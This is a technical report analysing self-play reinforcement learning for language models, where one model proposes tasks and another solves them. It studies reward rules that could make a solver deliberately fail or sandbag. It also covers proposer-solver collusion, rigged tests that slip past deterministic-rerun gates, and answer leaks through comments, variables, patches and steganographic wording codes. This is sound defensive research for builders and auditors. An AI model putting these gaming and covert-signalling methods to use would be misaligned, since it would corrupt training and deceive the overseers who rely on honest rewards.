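Here p̂ is a fraction of ten attempts. If it were the fraction answered correctly, the expected reward would peak at 0.75, when p = 0.5. For a solver near perfect performance, each percentage point of failure would add 0.02 to the proposer's reward, twice as much as under Absolute Zero's rule. Failing would therefore be worthwhile under pooled credit as long as λ was below 2.

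The next table, calculated for this report, gives the highest total that pooled credit could reach with a solver with perfect ability, and the success probability that produces it. The 1 − s column covers proposers that also earn the full reward for tasks nobody solves, as in *Search Self-play* and *Survive or Collapse*.

| λ | Absolute Zero's reward, 8 attempts | 1 − s for every task | Peak at one half, 10 attempts | Total if the solver always succeeds |
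|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 at p = 0.33 | 1.00 at p = 0 | 1.02 at p = 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 at p = 0.47 | 1.00 at p = 0 | 1.25 at p = 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 at p = 1 | 1.00 at any p | 1.31 at p = 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 at p = 1 | 2.00 at p = 1 | 2.00 at p = 1 | 2.00 |

A peak at one half produces milder failure than 1 − s, but over a wider range of λ.

None of this happens in R-Zero, because its proposer and solver are separate models and each stays frozen while the other trains. Its weakness is that no program checks the answers, so p̂ is the fraction of attempts that agree with the solver's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. When the solver alternates between two answers, whether the more common one is right makes a large difference to the solver but none to the proposer's reward, since the reward formula is symmetrical about one half.

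Suppose the solver knows the right answer but gives it in only four of ten attempts, and gives the same wrong answer in the other six. The proposer earns 0.8. The wrong answer becomes the training label, and the task passes R-Zero's filter, which keeps tasks where three to seven of the ten answers match the label. Training then rewards the solver for repeating the error. Own-role credit can't correct this because it relies on a check that doesn't come from the solver, and here the label does. Huang and colleagues point out that low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable, and their filter removes those cases, but it can't detect when an answer the solver repeats is wrong.

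### Rewarding measured improvement

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, argue against any reward that measures the model against itself, such as a solve rate or a majority vote, because the proposer can then drift towards degenerate or unlearnable tasks. They would rather reward the proposer for what its tasks achieve.

Their system, SOAR, starts a teacher (the proposer) and a student (the solver) as separate copies of one 3-billion-parameter model. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions with answers, and the student trains briefly on each set. The system then tests the student on 64 hard problems, drawn from a collection that the original model failed to solve in 128 tries. The teacher never sees these problems. Its reward for a set is:

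accuracy after training − accuracy before training

After each trial, the student returns to its earlier weights. If the teacher's average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, the student that trained on the best set becomes the new baseline, and later rewards measure improvement over it.

A student could raise this reward by scoring low before training. If a trainer credited the student's answers on that first test with the teacher's reward, it would reinforce the wrong ones, at every level of ability. SOAR doesn't train on those answers, and its algorithm gives a second protection that Sundaram and colleagues don't discuss. The teacher's update compares each set's reward with the average reward of the other sets from the same step. The same starting score is subtracted from every reward, so a student that deliberately did badly on the first test would raise them all equally and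 leave the teacher's update unchanged.

The starting score doesn't cancel in the promotion rule, which uses the reward itself. One extra failure among 64 problems adds about 0.016 to the reward (own calculation), more than the promotion threshold of 0.01. A student that deliberately missed one problem at each step could therefore be promoted without learning anything. At first the model has almost nothing to hold back, because the problems are ones it fails, but this changes as it improves. A builder could guard against such promotions by comparing the promoted student's score with the best score of any earlier version.

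If a model hid its ability during the 128 tries used to select hard problems, the selection would include problems it could already solve. A little training might then bring that ability out, and the teacher would earn a reward for recovering performance the model already had. SOAR's rewards give the model no reason to hide its ability, because the selection happens before training starts.

Sundaram and colleagues report that the generated questions brought a fourfold gain in single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They also found that rewarding real improvement avoided the instability and loss of variety they saw with self-referential rewards. The questions helped even though most of the teacher's answers were wrong, so a solver counted as failing in SOAR may only have given an answer that differs from the teacher's wrong one.

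The main drawback is the amount of compute required. *CompassPlay* includes a reimplementation of SOAR in which every step needed 16 short training runs, which produced only two to four distinct reward values for 256 proposed tasks. After 109 GPU-hours, the trained model's coding average was 42.2, below the untrained model's 46.6. This is weak evidence against SOAR because it comes from a single 20-step run that departed from the original method in five ways, including a different training algorithm for the student.

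### Rewarding a gap to an outside teacher

A second model can show whether a task that the solver fails is at least possible. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, use a frozen outside model for this. Here the "teacher" solves tasks and doesn't write them. The proposer plants a bug, and both the student and the teacher make four attempts to repair it. The proposer earns 1 in either of two cases:

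- the student fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds in at least two
- the student has mixed results and the teacher succeeds more often

Other valid bugs earn 0, and broken ones incur a penalty of up to 1. This removes most of the reward for impossible tasks, but it increases what the proposer gains when a capable student fails. If the teacher always fixes a bug and a single set of student attempts decides the outcome, the proposer earns 1 whenever the student fails at least once. Its expected reward is therefore 1 − p⁴, where p is the student's chance of success on each attempt. Under pooled credit with λ = 1, a student capable of always succeeding would maximize the total reward by succeeding with probability 0.63, which gives 1.47 compared with 1.00 for always succeeding. The student would gain from failing some of the time for any λ below 4 (own calculation).

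SWE-growth uses separate checkpoints for the two roles, each with its own reward, so the student doesn't have this incentive. When the student fails every attempt and the teacher succeeds reliably, the student trains by imitating the teacher's successful repairs, a remedy for total failure that GRPO lacks. In a pilot study, Liang and colleagues found that 47 of 63 groups of student attempts contained no success. The teacher succeeded in at least one of its four attempts on 17 of these 47 tasks. After twelve steps of imitation, the student had both successes and failures on three of five selected tasks that it had always failed before, so GRPO could then take over.

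Imitation would work on a student that was holding back as well as on one that lacked the skill, and an auditor can't tell from the gap which of the two it was. The gap may also be due to chance. If student and teacher both have a true success probability of 0.5, the proposer would still earn its reward on about 35% of valid tasks (own calculation, with one set of attempts each). Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one attempt can change a task's eligibility, and they treat the gap as a practical signal for selecting tasks, not as a measurement of ability.

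Over its first three rounds, the method raised the student from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository repairs. A version of Self-play SWE-RL with the same teacher and a similar budget reached 29.9%. That version kept the original proposer reward but also selected the student's training tasks differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the new reward contributed.

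### Rewarding gradient alignment

*CompassPlay* estimates a task's value without first training on it. It computes the gradient that would make a verified solution to the task more likely, and a second gradient for solutions to a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two. A reward near 1 means a small training step on the task should also help with the reference problems.

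The solve rate still decides whether a task is eligible, because the proposer gets the cosine only if the solver both succeeds and fails at least once. A failure helps the proposer when the solver would otherwise have succeeded on every attempt, and further failures add nothing. With eight attempts per task, a solver that fails one attempt in ten makes 57% of its tasks eligible (own calculation). The coding version also gives a fixed penalty to tasks the solver always or never solves, so its reward has the same jump at a solve rate of 1 that makes a few failures so valuable under pooled credit.

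Using the cosine removes another way for failure to be rewarded. The plain product of the two gradients grows with their length, and a solver that gives a correct solution a low probability usually has a longer gradient on it. Being bad at a task could then raise the proposer's reward without making the task more useful. The cosine avoids this because it does not depend on length. In single runs, it also gave better results than the product late in training, with 58.3 against 56.0 on coding and 48.1 against 45.2 on mathematics.

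The main comparison used one shared 7-billion-parameter model and changed only how the proposer trained.

| Proposer's training | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| None, solver only (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward (three runs) | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient alignment (three runs) | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The coding advantage over Absolute Zero's reward is much larger than the variation between runs. The mathematics advantage is less certain, since the alignment runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems with solutions written outside the system, and Absolute Zero's reward uses no such set. Some of the gain may come from this extra information about what to aim for.

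The copying described earlier, which reached 96% of eligible tasks, arose in theorem proving because the proposer saw its reference theorem in the prompt. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, which falls to zero as the new theorem's wording approaches the reference theorem's, kept the rate below 0.5% in later training. Compared with a plain difficulty reward, training on novelty alone led to 7.9 fewer solved target theorems on average, while training on the combined reward led to 13.6 more, again in single runs. The coding version avoids the problem by keeping the reference problems out of the proposer's prompt.

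### Taking the solver's results out of the reward

The most direct way to avoid rewarding deliberate failure is to leave the solve rate out of the proposer's reward. Wei and colleagues tested this in a version of Self-play SWE-RL where the proposer received +1 for a bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for one that didn't, regardless of how the solver did. The full reward, which includes the solve rate, did only slightly better on 1,231 repair tasks from two benchmarks, a difference they call largely negligible.

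Wei and colleagues suggest that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal, because a proposer can learn little from one number about what made a bug hard. The reward curve supports this. Between p = 0.15 and p = 0.45, Absolute Zero's expected reward varies by only about 0.11, while the reward for a single task near the peak has a standard deviation of about 0.25 (own calculation). A proposer would need many examples to learn that one difficulty in this range is better than another. Wei and colleagues add that, for the solver, tasks that are too easy or too hard waste effort but do no harm.

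A builder who doesn't need the solve rate in the reward can therefore remove it with little apparent downside. The proposer's expected reward then no longer depends on p, so even a bug that credits that reward to the solver's tokens can't train the solver to fail. The system can still use the solve rate to choose training tasks, in which case the solver's failures would affect its training data without raising either role's reward. For example, Self-play SWE-RL turns failed repairs into new bugs for the solver.

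The result may not carry over to systems with weaker checks. A proposer that gets the same reward for every valid task has no incentive to write difficult ones. Self-play SWE-RL limits this problem through its prompts and through checks that require a bug to touch a minimum number of files and break a minimum number of tests. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less than when the prompt told the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code. Absolute Zero's checks set no such minimum, so a proposer rewarded for validity alone could settle on very short programs. The ablation also lasted only 150 training steps, and a longer run might give the proposer time to learn more from the solve rate.

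### A proposer that needs no accomplice

Crediting each role only with its own reward, or using separate models for the two roles, keeps the proposer's reward from reaching the solver, but neither method prevents the proposer from setting the solve rate by itself. Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix that a sufficiently capable proposer could do this in several ways, and that the solver would then learn nothing useful.

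The simplest exploit is a test that ignores the solver's work. If the proposer can write tests, it can write one that passes at random 26% of the time. The solve rate then averages 0.26 whatever the solver does, and the proposer earns its maximum expected reward indefinitely. The solver still gets groups with both successes and failures, so GRPO produces large updates, but they add only noise because the results don't depend on the quality of the answers.

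Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't solve the problem. The test can compute its "random" number from the text of the submitted code, so that each solution always passes or always fails, but different solutions get different results. It can also check for the original, correct code and pass it. If the tests are fixed, the proposer can put the random failure in the program and obfuscate the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it. The solver's best response is to leave the code alone, since its edits can make things worse but not better.

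Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files before scoring, which rules out the simplest form of the first version. But the proposer also writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that turns their output into passes and failures. An auditor should check whether either one could introduce a random result. A gate that reran them on the same code would still miss a random-looking result computed from the code's text, because it would be the same on every run.

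Wei and colleagues add the caveat that a proposer unaware of its own setting might be unable to design such a strategy, even if it were superintelligent. To plan one, it would have to know that its reward depends on the solve rate and roughly which solve rate earns the most.

Training might still move the model partway toward collusion without any planning on its part. Real software has tests that pass or fail unpredictably, and a bug that involves one can have a solve rate between 0 and 1 for reasons unrelated to the solver's skill. The proposer then earns a reward and becomes more likely to produce similar bugs. This is an inference from the reward rule, and Wei and colleagues do not report seeing it.

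They also describe a "tunnel-vision" proposer, which needs even less freedom and could arise in Absolute Zero as well. It finds one way to adjust difficulty and uses only that. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can keep making the numbers longer, or it can chain ordinary problems together and require every answer to be right. A solver that gets each problem right 70% of the time has a 0.24 probability of completing a chain of four. When it improves to 90%, the probability for a chain of thirteen is 0.25 (own calculation). The tasks are valid and the solver tries throughout, but it practises only a narrow skill.

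They advise basing tasks on large and varied real data and keeping the proposer close to the strategy in its original instructions, which in practice means limiting how far self-play runs. A penalty for repetition may also help. R-Zero subtracts an amount from the proposer's reward that grows with the share of similar questions in the batch, and when Huang and colleagues removed this penalty, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. But R-Zero measures similarity by overlapping words, so a proposer that reused one source of difficulty in differently worded questions would avoid most of the penalty.

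## When hints pay and how they reach the solver

A proposer that can't rig the tests can still change the solve rate by giving the solver a hint. Whether the hint raises the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver would succeed without it. Under Absolute Zero's rule with eight attempts, a hint that raises the solver's success probability p from 0.01 to 0.25 increases the proposer's expected reward from 0.07 to 0.65, but a hint that raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces it from 0.40 to 0.10. Calculations in this section were done for this reference unless a source is named.

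Hints therefore raise the reward on tasks the solver can't solve unaided, and the reward is highest when the hint leaves the solver succeeding about one time in four. A stronger hint can still yield more reward than no hint if the task is hard enough without one.

| p without a hint | Expected reward without a hint | A hint pays if it leaves p below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
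| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.26 or more | 0.65 or less | No hint pays |

Under own-role credit, a complete leak earns the proposer no reward, so the proposer has no reason to write the most blatant hints, which are also the easiest to catch.

Suppose the proposer states the answer somewhere obscure, and the solver notices it in a quarter of its attempts. At first, the proposer receives close to its maximum reward. But the solver is rewarded for any correct answer, however it found it, so training reinforces the attempts that used the hint. By the time the solver uses the hint in 90% of its attempts, the proposer's expected reward has fallen to about 0.10.

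A hint that narrows the answer to four equally likely candidates stays useful to the proposer for longer. Even a solver that has fully learned to read the hint guesses correctly only a quarter of the time, so the proposer keeps earning 0.65. Because the solver succeeds by luck, its updates are mostly noise. It can do better only by learning the skill, but it is unlikely to learn the skill if it never succeeds by using it. Both roles earn more than they would without the hint while the solver fails to learn the task, which is collusion as defined earlier.

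The reward is the same for such a hint as for a fair reduction in difficulty. A proposer whose programs are too long to trace could shorten them or give away part of the answer, and if both bring p to 0.25, both get a reward of 0.65. Training will favour whichever the model happens to try more often. A countermeasure can therefore be useful even if it misses some hints, as long as it makes setting an easier task the more dependable way to get the same reward.

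Pooled credit changes these incentives because the proposer's tokens also receive the solver's reward. In the table, the proposer's total reward is its own reward plus λ times the average solver reward.

| p | Own-role credit | Pooled, λ = 0.5 | Pooled, λ = 1 | Pooled, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
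| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At λ = 1, a full leak on a nearly impossible task raises the total from 0.08 to 1.00, and pushing the solver's success rate past one in four lowers the total by almost nothing. Above λ = 1, every hint raises the total on every task the solver doesn't already master. An auditor who finds answers written out in plain text should therefore check the credit assignment first, because own-role credit wouldn't have encouraged such leaks.

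### What the proposer knows and the solver doesn't

The proposer can leak an answer only if it has it. When one model plays both roles, the proposer and solver have the same knowledge in their weights, so any information that only the proposer has must come from differences in their prompts or tools, or from work the proposer has already done. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), for example, one model writes questions from documents in a large corpus, then answers them without seeing the documents. Wei and colleagues cite it as doing better than self-play with no outside material.

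A task can be legitimately difficult because the proposer sees a document that the solver doesn't, so the solver has to work out an answer that the proposer can read. But this means the proposer always has something to leak, and the difficulty disappears if the document's content reaches the solver along with the question. An audit can start by listing everything that only the proposer sees.

For Absolute Zero, the list differs by type of task.

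| Task | What the solver must find | Does the proposer have it? | An easy place to leak it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The output | Only if it works it out | A comment stating the result |
| Abduction | An input that gives the output | Yes, it wrote one | A variable or comment in the program |
| Induction | A program | Yes, its prompt contains one | The message to the solver |

Zhao and colleagues found that global variables leaked answers most often in tasks where the solver had to infer the input. This fits the table, since the proposer of such a task has just written that input.

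A predictable answer can act as a hint without any text. If the proposer nearly always chose [1, 2, 3] as its input, a solver could learn to try that first and ignore the program. *Search Self-play* prevents this by sampling each answer from a set of 50,000 drawn from public training data and requiring the proposer to write a question that leads to it. Absolute Zero lets the proposer choose, so a builder could log how often the most common inputs recur.

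### Answers in the question's own text

The proposer in *Search Self-play* starts from the answer, so the simplest way to leak it is to repeat it in the question. The system rejects any question that contains the original answer. It runs this check early, together with rules against empty questions, very short questions and proposals made without a search, to avoid wasting computation on bad candidates. The proposer's prompt also forbids direct clues to the answer or to the intermediate steps.

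A filter that searches a question for the text of the answer can miss hints. In one published example, the given answer is "Roger (alien)", a character in an animated series, and the solver answers "Roger". A filter that looked for the full string would let through a question containing the name "Roger". Matching every accepted form of the answer would catch that question, but it would still miss a description that identifies the answer just as surely.

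In another example, the proposer had to write a question about Castle Drogo that needed three searches. It planned a route from the orangery at Hestercombe House to the architect Edwin Lutyens, and from him to the castle. But the question opens by asking for a twentieth-century castle in Devon, and few buildings fit that description. The solver looked up the architect first and finished in two searches. A solver that searched only for the opening description might have needed one. The description doesn't repeat the answer and is a fair part of the question, but it may let the solver skip the reasoning that the task was meant to train.

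A builder who adds a leak filter must also decide what reward to give a rejected proposal. *Search Self-play* gives it zero. When the researchers tried a reward of −0.1 for questions that failed the filters, the share of valid questions collapsed towards zero. They explain that the penalty pushed the proposer away from its current behaviour, making its output more random and so even less likely to be valid. The solver's reward rose meanwhile, but only because the solver was training repeatedly on a store of old questions.

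That result doesn't rule out penalties in general. The proposer's update in *Search Self-play* has no baseline, so a negative reward makes the sampled text less likely without favouring any particular alternative. Absolute Zero's penalty of −1 is harsher, but when most proposals fail, its baselines give the few valid ones a large positive advantage, which may be why training still works despite the penalty.

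### Comments, variables and messages in code

In Absolute Zero's deduction and abduction tasks, the solver reads the proposer's whole program, including comments, which Python ignores. Some comments explaining a function looked like the model's own notes, written between lines of code as it planned the next step. To make the tasks harder, Zhao and colleagues tried removing all comments and docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function) before the solver saw the program.

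Performance dropped significantly, though Zhao and colleagues give no figures in their appendix. They suggest that comments had served as messages from proposer to solver. These could contain hints that made otherwise impossible tasks solvable, and the solver could then learn from its successes. This matches the arithmetic above, where hints increase reward most when p is close to zero. It also means that a hint can help the solver, since an explanation that produces one or two successes on a task it always fails may start the learning.

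The trial can't establish that losing the hints caused the result. The researchers removed the comments before storing each program, and later proposer prompts take their examples from the store. A proposer that saw only code without comments might have stopped planning in comments and begun to write worse programs. Keeping the comments in the proposer's examples and removing them only from the solver's copy would separate the two explanations.

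Global variables were the more obvious leak. Zhao and colleagues worried that compromised tasks would waste computation, so they wrote a procedure to remove the variables. This also lowered performance, here on the self-play reasoning tasks. One explanation they offer is that the proposer was not told about the removal, so it was rewarded for a different program from the one it wrote. This makes the link between its choices and its reward harder to learn. They also believe that the solver still reasons through the task when the answer is in view, and may benefit from doing so.

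The second argument is weaker for a system that rewards only the final answer, because copying the value of a variable earns the same reward as reasoning towards it and takes fewer steps. A solver might well reason anyway, particularly early in training, but the reward doesn't encourage it to continue. The drop in performance isn't conclusive either, because removing leaked answers should lower a solver's success on its own tasks even if its ability is unchanged.

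In the end, Zhao and colleagues stripped comments and global variables only from the programs the model writes before training starts. Programs it proposes during training enter the store unaltered. The appendix describes no trial of renaming functions or variables, so a name such as `sum_of_even_digits` would reach the solver intact. Such a name describes the program fairly, but on an abduction task it could let the solver skip reading the code.

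Induction tasks are designed with an open channel for hints. The proposer's prompt includes an invitation to leave a message to help the "test subject", in any form other than the code itself, and an instruction to make the inputs and message together challenging but not impossible. That instruction comes close to describing what kind of task earns a reward, and a model would need to know that to plan its hints. Zhao and colleagues use hidden input-output pairs to discourage programs that merely list the examples, but a message could defeat this by listing the hidden pairs too. A simple extra check would reject any message that contains a hidden input with its output.

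### Leftovers in the environment

A software agent can explore a whole repository, so it may find the answer somewhere the proposer never meant as a message. In Self-play SWE-RL, the proposer can plant a bug by undoing a past fix from the project's history. The correct code would then remain in the version-control records, where the solver could find it with a single command. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues delete the `.git` directory, which holds those records, and start a new history with one commit. They cite an earlier report of the same loophole in evaluations on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

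The system builds the solver's repository from the original code and the proposer's patches. Log files or notes left elsewhere in the proposer's workspace shouldn't reach the solver this way. But the patches themselves contain text, and the proposer has a strong incentive to put hints in it. On Self-play SWE-RL's reward scale, a hint that raises p from 0.01 to 0.25 increases the proposer's reward from −0.68 to 0.37.

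The prompts therefore tell the proposer not to leave comments that reveal the bug or contain the original code. When it weakens tests to hide the bug, it must delete them or loosen their assertions rather than comment them out, which would leave obvious hints. Unlike deleting the history, these rules work only if the model follows them. None of the consistency checks Wei and colleagues describe looks for revealing comments.

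One check blocks some notes, apparently as a side effect. For each file that the bug patch changes, the system restores only that file and confirms that at least one failing test then passes. A new file containing only a note would fail this check, because removing it would not make any failing test pass. A comment inside a file that contributes to the bug would still pass the check.

The proposer could pass a hint more directly through the patch that weakens the tests. The solver's prompt contains this patch in reverse, as a statement of what the repaired code must do. If the proposer added a comment to a test file while weakening it, the solver would see that comment in its prompt as a line to delete. The checks require the patch to change only listed test files and to hide some of the failures, and an added comment violates neither condition. A builder could prevent this by generating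 the solver's specification from the original tests and discarding any text that the proposer added.

Apart from the patch, the solver's task description is a fixed template. Wei and colleagues first tried having the model write issue descriptions in ordinary language, but these tended to copy the test patches, made little sense and converged on the same patterns. They chose the template because they had no good way to judge free text automatically. The template also removes a channel for hints much like the message in Absolute Zero.

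Hints can also pass from one solver attempt to a later one through failed repairs. When the system reuses a failed repair as a new bug, the later solver may see comments in which the earlier one wrote down its diagnosis. These comments can make the new bug easier than it looks. Own-role credit doesn't reward leaving them, since the failed attempt scores −1 whatever happens afterwards. An auditor therefore shouldn't take them as evidence of a plan.

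### A check that makes the roles cooperate

In *Search Self-play*, no program can confirm that a question about the world has the stated answer, a problem that a code-running system can partly avoid. To stop the proposer from earning the full reward with wrong questions, the researchers collect every document it found while searching and ask a solver to answer the question from those documents, without using the search engine. If the solver gives the intended answer, the question enters training, and the real solver then attempts it with the search engine but without the documents.

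In the check, the proposer and the solver both benefit from a correct answer. The proposer has to find documents that support the answer and write a question that leads a reader of those documents to that answer. In the attempts that follow, the two roles have opposing interests again.

The researchers explain that training on both objectives together was inefficient because the proposer can exploit the competitive objective unless a question is completely correct. If the rewards are added, an unanswerable question earns 0 for the check and 1 for defeating the solver, so training would reinforce it. Rejection sampling discards questions that fail the check and keeps sampling until the batch is full, so an unanswerable question almost always earns nothing, even if it defeats the solver.

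The condition changes which hints raise the proposer's expected reward. Let c be the chance that a question passes the check and p the solver's chance of success when it does its own searching. The proposer's expected reward is c × (1 − p). This table uses invented values of c and p to show the effect.

| Question | c | p | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Clear, needs several searches | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
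| The same, with an open hint | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Vague, but obvious from the documents | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

So the check favours questions that act as hints only to someone who holds the proposer's documents. Hints that help the searching solver raise p and lose more than they gain. The researchers observed questions of the favoured kind. One was just "Temptations singer", with Otis Williams as the intended answer. The group has had many singers, but Williams dominated the proposer's documents, so a reader of those documents would pick him. The solver searched for the phrase and found Terry Weeks, another member. The researchers also describe a hypothetical question about the earliest-born person, which a reader could answer from five biographies but not by searching the whole corpus.

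To counter this, the researchers mix in documents from other proposals in the same batch. The proposer can't predict which documents will be added, so a question that works only with its own small set becomes riskier. They compared different amounts of this noise on a 7-billion-parameter model, using average scores on simpler questions and on multi-step questions.

| Check | Simpler questions | Multi-step questions |
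|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| No unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The check clearly helps on simpler questions. The benefit of noise is less certain, because the multi-step score falls with one document, rises with four and falls again with seven, which could partly reflect variation between runs. The scores also measure the trained solver's performance, so they don't show how many vague questions passed the check.

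Random documents would probably not have caught the Temptations question, since few of them would mention another member of the group. Documents retrieved by searching for the question would be a harder test. The solver's search found a rival answer that way, and a check that included it would have involved choosing between two singers.

During training, the share of questions that passed rose from near zero to about 50%, which the researchers take as a sign of better questions. A proposer that learned to write vague questions suited to its documents would produce the same rise. A builder could distinguish the two explanations by sampling accepted questions that the solver always fails and checking whether they have other valid answers.

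The paper presents the checker as the solver itself, but by default the system uses a fixed model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to sample more efficiently. This makes a private understanding between the roles less likely to pass the check. When the model in training is a different one, a question that only that model could interpret would tend to fail. The protection is incomplete because many of the models trained in the paper also belong to the Qwen family and may share some of the checker's associations.

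### Codes that only the network reads

The proposer could convey part of an answer even in a form people can't read, such as the order of items in a list, the choice between two equivalent loops or the names of variables. A few bits can be enough to help the solver. If it has 100 equally likely answers to choose from, it guesses right 1% of the time. To raise this to 25%, the proposer only has to rule out all but four answers. That takes about 4.6 bits, so five choices between two equally natural wordings would be enough.

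A text filter would miss such a code because the task uses ordinary words and contains neither the answer nor an explanatory comment. A person reading one task would find nothing wrong with it either, since the pattern exists only across many tasks, as a correlation between wording and answer. Rewording a task could remove that correlation, so paraphrase tests are useful on a running system.

Two separate networks would have to develop the code together, one learning to write it while the other learned to read it, and neither would gain much until they agreed. Shared weights make this easier. If training has linked a certain variable name with small even numbers, the link may affect both which name the model writes as proposer and which answer it guesses when it reads that name as solver. Each role's reward can then strengthen this faint initial code until the solve rate is so high that the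 proposer's reward starts to fall.

Wei and colleagues make a related argument that many languages would work in any game that requires communication, and that some would be more efficient than a human one because they could be specialised for that game. They think it implausible that a model would keep using natural language through extended self-play, even if it began with it, and they cite work by Kottur and colleagues from 2017 in which agents communicated effectively without anything resembling human language. They advise against training language skills through self-play without continued exposure to human text. Their argument makes drift plausible, but it isn't evidence that a proposer has ever used drift to pass answers, and they don't claim to have seen this.

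### Hidden signals in CycleGAN

In a well-known case, networks learned a hidden code while translating images. CycleGAN trains one network to turn images of one kind into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, and a second network to turn them back. The training requires the map to look real. It also includes a cycle-consistency loss, which requires the second network to recover the original photograph from the map. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so the second network should be unable to recover the photograph well.

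Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) explained how it happened anyway in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. The recovered photographs contained details, such as marks on roofs, that were not visible in the maps. The first network had encoded them in faint, high-frequency variations that people could hardly see, and the second network had learned to decode them. The researchers confirmed this by altering a map almost imperceptibly so that the second network produced a different photograph they had chosen. Neither network needed a concept of hiding, because the loss rewarded recovering the photograph and the maps had to look real, so the details could not be stored visibly.

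The resemblance to a proposer and solver is real, but CycleGAN's training signal is far more informative. If x is the photograph, m the map and x̂ the recovered photograph, the chain rule gives the part of the first network's gradient that comes from recovery:

∂loss/∂weights = ∂loss/∂x̂ · ∂x̂/∂m · ∂m/∂weights

The middle factor passes through the second network and measures how a small change to each pixel of the map would affect the recovered photograph. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, a single example gives the first network 196,608 separate directions for improvement.

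Own-role credit provides nothing comparable, because the proposer's output is sampled text and no derivative passes from the solver's answer back into the words of the task. The proposer receives one number per task. Under Absolute Zero's rule with eight attempts, that number can take eight values, so it carries at most three bits. To discover a code, the proposer would have to find useful wordings by chance and have this noisy number reinforce them. The incentives also differ, since CycleGAN's recovery loss keeps falling until the hidden message is complete, whereas Absolute Zero's reward stops favouring hints once the solver succeeds about one time in four.

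Pooled credit brings the proposer's incentive closer to CycleGAN's because the proposer gains when the solver succeeds, but the training signal is still a single number per task. For efficiency, a developer might pass internal vectors from the proposer to the solver instead of sampled words, and train through them. The proposer would then receive a full gradient, as in CycleGAN, and training could precisely adjust it to hide answers in the vectors, which a text filter can't check. Passing only sampled text between the roles avoids this.

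## What sharing weights adds

If each role is credited only with its own reward, the proposer's reward is not applied to the solver's tokens. But when both roles share one set of weights, every update for the proposer also changes the solver. This can make the solver better or worse. Unlike pooled credit, it has no built-in tendency to produce the failures that would raise the proposer's reward.

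### How a proposer update moves the solver

Let g be the proposer's gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights to make well-rewarded tasks more likely, and let η be the step size. The solver's success probability p on a given task also depends on the weights, and its gradient ∇p points in the direction that raises p fastest. After a small proposer step, to first order:

change in p ≈ η × (g · ∇p)

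The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. Suppose only two weights matter, with g = (0.2, −0.9) and ∇p = (0.3, 0.1). The inner product is 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03, so a step of size 0.1 along g lowers p by 0.003, for example from 0.600 to 0.597. A solver step of the same size along ∇p raises p by 0.010, so the solver still improves in that round, but only by 0.007. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, in which case g is the rescaled direction. Derivations and calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.

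Whether such a change raises the proposer's reward depends on the task. Under Absolute Zero's rule with eight attempts, a drop of 0.003 from p = 0.6 raises the proposer's expected reward by about 0.003. The same drop from p = 0.1 lowers it by about 0.008, because the task is already too hard.

The four-term gradient shows why training doesn't select the sign. The full gradient of the proposer's expected reward is A + C, where A changes which tasks the proposer writes and C changes how the solver answers them. Own-role credit moves the weights along A alone, which changes the proposer's expected reward by about

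η × (A · A + A · C)

A · A is the intended effect, a better choice of tasks. It is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. A · C is the effect of spillover on the proposer's reward, and it can have either sign because the update never computes C. Pooled credit would add C to the update, which would introduce C · C, another sum of squares. That term would systematically push the solver toward failures that raise the proposer's reward.

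Training doesn't usually reinforce spillover, even when it raises the proposer's reward. If the solver gets worse at everything and all proposals earn 0.1 more, the average reward also rises by 0.1, so subtracting it leaves every proposal's advantage unchanged.

### How opposed updates can hold the solver back

The solver's own updates weaken as its success probability p approaches 1. When k of its 8 attempts succeed, the push on its log-odds is √(k(8 − k)), as given earlier. This push averages 1.68 at p = 0.90 and 0.21 at p = 0.99. If the proposer's updates pull the log-odds down by a constant amount in the same units, the solver stops improving at the p where the average push equals that pull.

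| Proposer's downward pull | Success probability at which the solver stops improving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1.68 | 0.90 |
| 3.04 | 0.75 |

These resting points are stable because, if p drops further, more groups contain a failure and the solver's push gets stronger. But the average push peaks at 3.71, when p = 0.5, so a pull stronger than that would drive p towards zero. Even with a pull of 1.68, a solver that starts below p = 0.10 gets worse instead of climbing to 0.90, because too few of its groups contain a success.

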